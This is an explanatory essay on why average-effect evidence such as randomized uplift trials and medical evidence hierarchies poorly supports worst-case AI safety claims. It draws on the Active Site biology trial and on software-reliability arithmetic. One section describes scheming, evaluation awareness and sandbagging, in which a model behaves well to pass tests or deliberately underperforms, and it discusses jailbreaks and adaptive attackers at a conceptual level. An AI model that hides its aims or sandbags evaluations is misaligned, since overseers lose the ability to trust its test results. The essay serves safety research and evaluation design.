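# Average-effect evidence and worst-case safety claims about AI

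## How evidence hierarchies work and what a worst-case claim says

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how far readers should trust their results. A Canadian task force on periodic health examinations published an early one in 1979. Dozens have followed, and nearly all put randomized trials, or reviews that pool them, at or near the top. Researchers who study AI risks have begun to borrow the ranking. But medicine developed it to judge claims about a treatment's average effect, whereas many AI safety claims are that a failure almost never happens, that no attacker with limited means can cause it, or that a model is not concealing what it would do outside a test.

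### How medicine ranks evidence

Most hierarchies resemble the five-level table for clinicians in *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* (Iddagoda, 2026). Systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which collect and statistically combine the results of several randomized controlled trials, are at the top. Single trials, which randomly assign people to a treatment or comparison group, are second. Cohort and case-control studies, which compare people without randomizing them, are third. Case series and case reports, which describe one or a few patients, are fourth, and expert opinion and laboratory work are last.

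The levels differ mainly in bias, which *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a systematic deviation from the true effect of an intervention in a given population. A larger study reduces random error but not bias. For example, several case-control studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they had pancreatic cancer, and more data of the same kind would have shown the same thing. Smoking explained the association, because smokers drank more coffee than nonsmokers, and heavy smokers drank the most. Epidemiologists call this confounding.

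Ranking evidence by study design alone is crude, since a sloppy trial can mislead more than a careful cohort study. In GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the grading system most used in medicine, the design therefore determines only the starting rating. More than 100 organisations use GRADE, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of health care. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) contains Cochrane's instructions. Reviewers take one outcome at a time and rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence on it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, while non-randomized studies start at low because of confounding and self-selection into treatment.

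Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level for each: risk of bias in the conduct of the studies, inconsistency between their results, indirectness (the people or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question), imprecision, and publication bias, which arises when unwelcome results go unpublished. They can raise the rating for three reasons: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and confounding that would have worked against the result. Guyatt and colleagues give thresholds for a large effect. If treated people run more than twice the risk of untreated people, or less than half, reviewers consider raising the rating one level. If the risk is more than five times as high, or less than a fifth, they consider raising it two. The reasoning is that confounders strong enough to produce such a gap are uncommon. For example, the odds of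 sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for babies who sleep on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues would rate this evidence up even though it does not come from trials.

Guyatt and colleagues also make an exception, relevant to safety claims, in which the value of a study design depends on the claim. They normally rate evidence from a study with no comparison group as very low certainty, but they count the evidence from one such study as equal to that of a rigorous trial. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, the study found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates in a given month without the procedure, so a comparison group would have shown a rate close to zero.

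The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, so a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when enough is at stake.

### What a randomized trial estimates

The case for randomization rests on the idea of potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), the outcome if she takes the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome if she does not. The effect of the treatment on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because she either takes the treatment or doesn't. Seeing both outcomes would require what *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for nutrition researchers, calls "parallel universes".

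What a study can estimate is the mean of these differences over a population, the average treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

E stands for the expected value, or mean. The formula gives the mean outcome if everyone took the treatment, minus the mean outcome if no one did.

Suppose now that people choose for themselves, and a researcher compares those who took the treatment with those who did not. The difference between the two group means has two parts:

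(average effect among the takers) + (E[Y(0)] among the takers − E[Y(0)] among the others)

The second bracket is the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had taken anything. For the coffee drinkers, it was the extra cancer that smoking caused. Random allocation makes this bracket zero in expectation, because a coin toss is unrelated to people's potential outcomes and to their features, including those no researcher thought to measure. It also makes the average effect among the takers equal, in expectation, to the average effect among everyone enrolled. According to the primer *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, the two groups need exchangeable potential outcomes, meaning that swapping the groups would not change the expected result, but they need not be identical.

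"Unbiased" here means only that the average of the estimates over many hypothetical repetitions of the trial equals the true value, according to the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, whom *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes. The estimate from any single trial may still be wrong, though larger groups make big errors less likely.

Even a perfect trial that compares group means measures only the average effect. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points in half the patients and raises it by ten in the rest, its average effect is zero, and the trial's result will be the same as for a drug that affects no one. Critics within medicine have long made this point. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarizes the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright as arguing that an average may have little practical value when effects vary widely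 between people.

### Three kinds of safety claim

AI models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal one time and dangerous help the next. The elicitation probability q(x) is the probability that request x makes the model produce the behaviour in question. Safety claims differ in how they use q(x).

An average claim is about the mean failure rate, p = E[q(x)], over the requests that ordinary users send. Examples are "The model gives harmful medical advice in 0.5% of conversations" and "The new model gives such advice half as often as the old one."

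A tail claim says that a failure happens less often than some very small rate under stated conditions of use. What such a rate amounts to depends on the scale of use. If each of N uses independently carries a chance p of failure, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = one in a million and N = one million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. At ten million uses it passes 99.99%. A developer who wants no more than a 1% chance of any failure in a million uses needs p to be about one in 100 million. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites civil aviation's design target for catrastrophic failures, below one in a billion per flight hour, but only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics and its failure modes are poorly defined. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is not true if a request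 that causes failures spreads from user to user.

A null result, in which a test or trial does not find the failure it looked for, can be weak evidence for a tail claim. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. None of the 2,821 travellers developed a blood clot in the lungs, and reviewers may rate that finding as high in certainty if the researchers looked for clots properly. That rating is sensible for a traveller wondering about stockings, because a risk of 1 in 100 would almost certainly have produced at least one clot. But a risk of one in a million would still have produced no clots 99.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another, is then about 1.003 in favour of "never" over "one in a million", so the result should hardly change anyone's belief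 between those two.

A worst-case claim says that no input, attacker or situation within a stated set produces the failure, or produces it more often than a stated rate. For attacks it can take this form, with f(a) for the probability that attack a succeeds and ε for the rate that the claim allows:

max f(a) ≤ ε, over all attacks a within budget B

The attack budget B limits the attacker's skill, time, access and computing power. Without such a limit, the claim is empty or false, because an attacker who can steal and retrain the model can make it do nearly anything. The formula does not include the mean over ordinary use.

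Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated procedure and scoring rule. This rate is also an average, and it covers only the attacks the testers tried. The best attack can succeed far more often than the average one, and an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack in response, is looking for the best one. Navaie notes that researchers can set out to show that a hazard is absent and still report only mean performance under attack. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, only four reported any worst-case or adversarial results, though the sample is too small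 to establish a rate for the field.

Some worst-case claims, such as the claim that a model is not scheming, involve no outside attacker. Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, including behaving well in order to pass tests. A scheming model would rely on evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, and might engage in sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on the test. The claim that a model is not scheming covers every situation it may meet, especially those in which nothing suggests that anyone is checking, which testers have trouble staging. Navaie writes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. That would be true only if scheming models passed more often than honest ones. The more ordinary worry is that both pass at nearly the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and a pass provides little evidence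 about whether the model is scheming.

No single test covers such claims, so Navaie and others want developers to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models, A and B, both fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. Model A has the same chance of failing on every request. Model B always fails on one type of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, and never fails on anything else.

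| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least one failure in 10,000 ordinary requests | 63% | 63% |
| Success within 100 tries, sending ordinary requests blindly | about 1% | about 1% |
| Success within 100 tries, knowing the rare type | about 1% | 100% |

Models A and B tie on the average claim. They also tie on the tail claim, as long as users keep sending ordinary requests independently of one another. A trial that randomly assigned people to A or B would correctly estimate a difference of zero, because the average effect of switching between them is zero. A larger trial would only narrow the margin of error around that estimate.

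In the worst case, within a budget of 100 tries, the best attack on A succeeds about 1% of the time, while the best attack on B succeeds every time and needs only one try. The worst case covers every attack in the budget, including the right request, even if few attackers would think of it. Someone who finds this standard too strict can assume that attackers don't know which request works, and claim only that 100 blind tries will seldom succeed. That claim is true of B, but it stops being useful once someone finds the type of request that works, which takes 10,000 blind tries on average, and posts it online.

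Model A is not safe against everyone either: an attacker who automates 100,000 tries will almost certainly get a failure.

A tester who has seen a single failure can tell the models apart by sending the same request once more. Model A will almost certainly not fail the second time, and Model B will fail again. This result is a case report, which ranks near the bottom of an evidence hierarchy, but it distinguishes two models that would look the same in a trial of any size if the analysts only counted failures.

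A low average failure rate guarantees that requests on which the model is likely to fail are rare in ordinary use. Since q(x) cannot be negative, the share of ordinary requests on which a model fails with probability t or more is at most p/t (Markov's inequality). If p is 1 in 10,000, requests on which the model fails at least half the time make up at most 1 in 5,000 ordinary requests. But the average does not limit how likely the model is to fail on those rare requests, and attackers do not choose requests in the same proportions as ordinary users.

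### The ranking carried over to AI

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, which works on biological threats, borrows the idea explicitly. It ranks theoretical arguments lowest, followed by evals (tests of a model's abilities run on a computer), uplift studies (which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task), and finally actual incidents. SecureBio considers uplift trials, when done correctly, the most convincing evidence of AI's impact on real-world lab success. This is hard to fault as a claim about average effects, because randomization gives an unbiased estimate of how much a model changes a group's success rate.

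A ranking made for average claims misranks evidence for tail claims and worst-case claims. Evidence for a tail claim is limited mainly by the number of uses observed. A trial of 200 people, each using a model once, has a 0.02% chance of containing even one instance of a one-in-a-million failure, so a large set of usage records with no comparison group may be worth more, as the colonoscopy records were. For a worst-case claim the order can reverse, because one reproducible jailbreak within the budget refutes the claim, while no trial among ordinary users, however large, can establish it.

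GRADE already has a partial remedy, since reviewers mark evidence down for indirectness, and an average offered in support of a worst-case claim is very indirect. But marking down the trial does not help reviewers rate other kinds of evidence. GRADE sets starting ratings for randomized trials and non-randomized studies of interventions, and it has no obvious place for a month of failed attacks by a skilled red team or for a mathematical proof.

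The opposing view, which has considerable merit, is that a trial remains the least biased evidence available for any kind of claim. A jailbreak shows that a model will print certain instructions. Whether those instructions raise anyone's chance of doing harm is a causal question, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the model's help from what the same person would have managed with a search engine. Red teaming results also depend on who the testers are and when they give up, and red teaming has no randomization to correct for this. Navaie, who argues for worst-case standards, grants that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and points out that clinical trials improved medical knowledge without covering every patient.

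People who hold this view need not trust every null result. SecureBio warns that readers may take a trial's outcome to mean there is no risk when they should conclude that the trial's design can't detect the risk, and that a false all-clear does far more harm here than a false alarm. As a safeguard, testers can include a positive control, a system known to have the fault, to check that their method can find it.

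Much of the disagreement depends on how unevenly a system's failures are spread over requests, users and situations. If real models resemble A, a well-measured average provides most of the evidence needed for a worst-case claim, at least for an attacker with few tries, but it provides almost none if they resemble B.

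## What randomized trials of AI assistance can and cannot show

A model's effect on its users may be as uneven as Model B's failures, helping a few people a great deal and most people not at all. An uplift trial measures the average of these effects. Biology is a good field for testing how much we can learn about dangerous misuse from that average, because a research group called Active Site has run a biology trial large enough to rank near the top of SecureBio's hierarchy.

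### The biorisk evidence hierarchy

SecureBio puts theoretical arguments in the lowest tier because they are easy to produce and seldom convince sceptics. This tier includes expert interviews, forecasts, and comparisons with AI's usefulness in fields such as coding. Theoretical arguments started research on AI and biological risk, but they are a weak basis for consequential decisions.

Evals come second because they test the model itself. Building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and rerunning it on each new model costs far less, so SecureBio compares evals to test-tube experiments in drug development. Evals can also help rule out a danger, because a model probably can't pass on information that testers couldn't get out of it despite their best efforts. But an eval score is usually a lower bound on ability, since better prompts, web search or further training can raise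 it, and the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Uplift studies rank third because they test people using the model. A model may answer expert questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Actual incidents rank highest, although SecureBio expects even these to be hard to interpret. It guesses that the first people to cause biological harm with AI will be people who could almost have done it without AI, and investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference.

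SecureBio does not assign a separate tier of evidence to demonstrations, such as a single transcript of a model giving dangerous help. It treats them mainly as a way to present other evidence, but grants that they can prove a capability exists. That concession matters a lot for worst-case safety claims, because one such proof can refute a claim of this kind.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, thinks that evals can no longer rule out danger as well as they once did. In a post for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, he notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A low score on such a test was reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory. He also disputes that trials cost far more than evals. The Active Site trial cost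 $1.9 million, and he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The laboratory was open to them for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

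The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

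The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone judged them.

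Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome as completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives each outcome's risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
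|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1 (no effect), but most are wide. Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. (The upper limit matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after finding that the main one was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a registered result.

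Other results also suggested that the models helped modestly. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembly, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

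The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when so few people succeeded. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate observed without models, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the models helped some kinds of people more than others, but they had enough successes to do so only for growing cells. They detected no difference in the effect by reasoning ability, experience of biology, experience of language models or number of YouTube searches, though the intervals are again wide. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning score could have multiplied the models' effect on the odds of success by anywhere from 0.39 to 2.27. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized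 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, warn that testing for such differences takes about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect. Even then, a subgroup analysis gives only an average for each group, so it does not show which individuals the model helped.

### How many people the model could have helped

Each participant in the trial worked either with a model or without one. In medicine, researchers can sometimes give a patient two treatments in turn, but a novice who has learned to grow cells cannot unlearn it before trying again with a model. So the trial shows what share of people succeed in each group, but not whether the same sort of people succeed in both.

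Write p1 for the share who succeed with the model and p0 for the share who succeed without it. Everyone belongs to one of four types. Some succeed either way (share s), some only with the model (h, for helped), some only without it (k, for hindered), and the rest fail either way. Then

p1 = s + h

p0 = s + k

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

h − k = p1 − p0

The trial estimates the right-hand side, which does not determine h on its own. What limits h is that everyone the model helps is among those who succeed with it, and also among those who fail without it. Hence

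max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Based on the trial's point estimates, the share of people the model moved from failure to success on the core tasks is between 0 and 5.2%. The next table gives the two extremes for 1,000 people like the participants.

| | Model helps nobody | Model helps as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 52 | 0 |
| Succeed only with the model | 0 | 52 |
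| Succeed only without the model | 14 | 66 |
| Fail either way | 934 | 882 |

Both columns would produce the same trial result, 52 successes per 1,000 with the model and 66 without. A trial of a million people would narrow the wide intervals but still not show which column is correct, because more participants would only make the estimates of p1 and p0 more precise.

These figures don't account for sampling error. The 95% interval for four successes in 77 is about 2% to 12.6%, so the share of people the model helped could be more than twice the maximum in the table.

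The right-hand column is unlikely because it requires that everyone who would have succeeded without the model failed with it. Some people are good at laboratory work, and those with higher reasoning scores succeeded more often on the cell task. But the left-hand column is not obviously right either, since models that give wrong DNA sequences could well have misled some people while helping others.

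Narrowing the range requires an added assumption, such as that the model never hinders anyone. In that case k is zero and h equals p1 − p0. The trial's estimate of that difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the model would have helped at most about 7% of people. This assumption may be roughly true, but randomization does not guarantee it.

The same difficulty affects a measure that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes for dangerous capabilities. The measure divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it. If people cannot do a task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. But if even a few people in a group succeed unaided, the group's ratio is finite. The Active Site ratio is 0.79 in both columns of the table, including the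 one in which 52 people in 1,000 gain an ability they lacked.

### Recruited novices and determined attackers

Even if we knew h exactly, it would describe only people like the recruits. A worst-case claim about misuse covers every person within the attack budget, including kinds of people whom no trial enrolled. Vaccaro and colleagues list this among the differences between research on misuse and ordinary research on AI assistance. In misuse research, the concern is how much a model helps a determined attacker, while studies of benign uses measure average gains for typical users.

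Researchers who run these trials know the problem well. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them about 16 studies, seven of which aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. The researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects, so readers who overlook who took part may extrapolate too confidently. This is testimony from a small group of practitioners, and one co-author was also lead author on the Active Site trial. RAND released the study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), which may not have gone through peer review.

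Participants in the Active Site trial varied widely in how they used AI. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although a photograph of a failing experiment might be the best way for a novice to ask for help. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may get little from AI at first but a good deal after six months of practice. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. That counts against the idea that persistence alone would have been enough, but the trial did not randomize how much people used the models, and weaker participants may have asked for more help.

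Participants in the trial also had at most 156 hours, worked alone, and were not allowed to study the subject at home, while an attacker may have months, accomplices and better software. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials on hand and some tasks were simpler than the real work. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against concluding from the results that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project, and against using them as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

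Novices may also be the wrong people to study if the aim is to find the largest effect. By the point estimates in the table above, at least 88% of them failed with or without a model, and experts would presumably succeed either way. A model is most likely to move people from failure to success if they are somewhere in between, which fits SecureBio's guess about who the first offenders will be. Such people know enough to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that lacking this knowledge is one reason novices gained so little from models that do so well on expert questions.

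The choice of task narrows the claim further. Researchers have to pick one route to a harmful result to study, and another practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

### Results that expire

Active Site gave participants the best models available in June 2025, including Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. It added OpenAI's GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The comparison between the groups is still fair because everyone in the model group got the new models at the same time. However, it measures the effect of a changing set of models, none of which was new when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

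Null results become outdated sooner than positive ones. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay observed that if one model gives dangerous uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. But we can't infer from a weaker model's failure to help that a stronger one will also fail.

SecureBio hopes to stretch each trial further with what it calls correlates of uplift. Researchers would go through the participants' conversations, find where a model failed to get someone past an obstacle, and build an eval to check whether newer models still fail there. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version, which predicts uplift U from a model's scores B1 to Bn on n benchmarks:

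U ≈ β1B1 + β2B2 + … + βnBn

The weights β come from past trials, and a new model would need its own trial only as a spot check or when its predicted uplift crosses a threshold. The idea is sensible, but estimating several weights takes many trials, and SecureBio counted only Active Site's trial as large enough. The formula would also be least reliable for models much stronger than those in past trials, and it would still predict only average uplift.

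Righetti would rather run more trials, perhaps two a year, with benchmarks covering the months between. In the METR post he limits this plan to releases that a developer can partly reverse, such as a model run on the company's own servers, where it can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The plan excludes releases of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a company cannot take them back once they are published.

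### What the trial changed

Although the trial had little power to detect a doubling of a small success rate, it was strong enough to refute what well-informed people believed about novices in a setting like this one. Before seeing the results, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without models and 27% to complete them with models. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points is also far above the upper end of the interval for the difference, which is 6.9 points.

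Righetti makes this case in the METR post. He reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also settled a disagreement among experts about how often novices succeed with the internet alone. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 points, readers will know the gain starts from a low base.

If hardly anyone succeeds with the model, the share of people it could have helped is also small, because h cannot exceed p1 however the individual effects are distributed. Had 60% succeeded in both groups, the average effect would again have been about zero, but the model could have moved as many as 40% of people from failure to success. Readers of a null result should therefore look at the two success rates as well as the difference between them.

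Righetti cautions that the trial addressed one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. He says studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. A trial also measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may understate what the model could do once people have learned to use it or built better tools around it. He says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. He thinks trials may be "first among equals" but shouldn't be the sole basis for judging risk.

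### Designing trials for safety claims

Researchers still disagree about which mistake to try hardest to avoid when designing a trial. Among their 33 guidelines for trials of AI, Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. They worry that false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues share SecureBio's view that missing a danger is the worse mistake, so they would keep the threshold at 0.05 and enrol enough people for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

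The choice of significance threshold makes a large practical difference. Active Site planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect it expected, using a one-sided test at 0.05. At 0.005, a trial of the same size would have had only about a 64% chance of detecting it. A stricter threshold makes sense when a company claims that its model improves productivity. But when the claim is that a model is safe, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a missed effect will look like evidence of safety.

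Both groups recommend equivalence tests for null results. In these tests, researchers state in advance how large an effect would matter, and call the effect negligible only if the whole interval around their estimate falls within that limit. By this standard, Active Site's result would rule out an average gain of 15 percentage points, but not one of five. It would also rule out a fivefold increase in success, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of an effect worth detecting, but not a doubling. An equivalence test is clearly better than reporting "no significant difference", but it tests only the size of the average effect.

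Kelly and colleagues come closer to addressing individual effects. They ask researchers to plan subgroup analyses in advance, because an average can hide harm to some groups. They also ask researchers to state where readers should not extrapolate the findings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

Trials could also move closer to the worst case by selecting people who are already good at getting help from models, training them for longer, and giving them more time. Researchers could then study the successful participants one by one. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that AI trials leave unusually detailed records of what each person asked and what the model answered. Such a record can show that a model got a particular person past an obstacle that had stopped them for weeks, which a comparison of group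 means cannot show. In the Active Site trial, only four people with access to a model completed the core tasks, few enough that reviewers could read all their conversations with it.

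## How many clean tests a rare failure requires

Sending requests to a model costs much less than running a trial with people, so testers can send hundreds or thousands and count the failures. They often find none. The lowest failure rate they can then claim depends mainly on how many requests they sent, and they can calculate it before they start.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A clean run is therefore unlikely if p is high, and statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

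(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, zero failures in n independent tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For 520 clean tests, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For the 2,821 air travellers in the stocking trials, it is about 1 in 940.

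Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Keeping the chance of any failure in a million uses to about 1% requires a failure rate of one in 100 million. Lowering the bound to that rate takes about 300 million clean tests, or 300 for each use.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. The rule assumes that someone scores every answer correctly. If the scorer misses half the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

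### Why testing alone could not certify aircraft software

Engineers faced this arithmetic when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft and power plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss civil aviation's target failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour. Even at that rate, according to a calculation they cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

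Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

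Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

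Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI developers have a similar advantage, because they can run many copies of a model at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Judging a language model's advice on a dangerous experiment may require an expert.

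Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long clean run says about the future. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about λ treats all its values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives her a belief about λ with density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of survival over that belief gives

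P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there are therefore only even odds that the next thousand will be clean, and about a 0.1% chance that the next million will be. The result for separate tests is nearly identical. After 520 clean prompts, an observer who began with no idea of the failure rate should give about even odds that the next 520 will be clean too.

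### What prior knowledge adds

Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust what they have built. But when the test is much shorter than the period the claim covers, confidence in the claim comes almost entirely from that prior trust. They consider an observer who concludes, after 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, she must have given it a 45.8% chance before any testing, so the test raised her estimate by about four percentage points.

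Such trust could come from a development method with a good record. If the method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next product will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 92%, well short of near-certainty. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The same objection applies to an AI developer who cites the safe record of ten earlier models, and a new model is usually more capable than its predecessors.

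Designers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance that never credited safety software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 clean tests can support a claim of that rate, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for the remaining reliability they needed.

Since 2011, researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who have some prior knowledge but not enough to justify a complete probability distribution. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 75% confident the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion possible under any distribution consistent with that statement.

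*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how many more tests this caution requires. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% probability that the next 46 uses will go without a failure. If she starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, she needs about 4,600 clean tests. If she keeps only the probabilities that this starting belief gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, she needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Most of the apparent strength of the first result therefore came from details of her starting belief that she may have had no evidence for. Salako and Muhammad grant that demonstrating extremely low failure rates is often still infeasible, and that conservative methods will need strong prior knowledge to do it.

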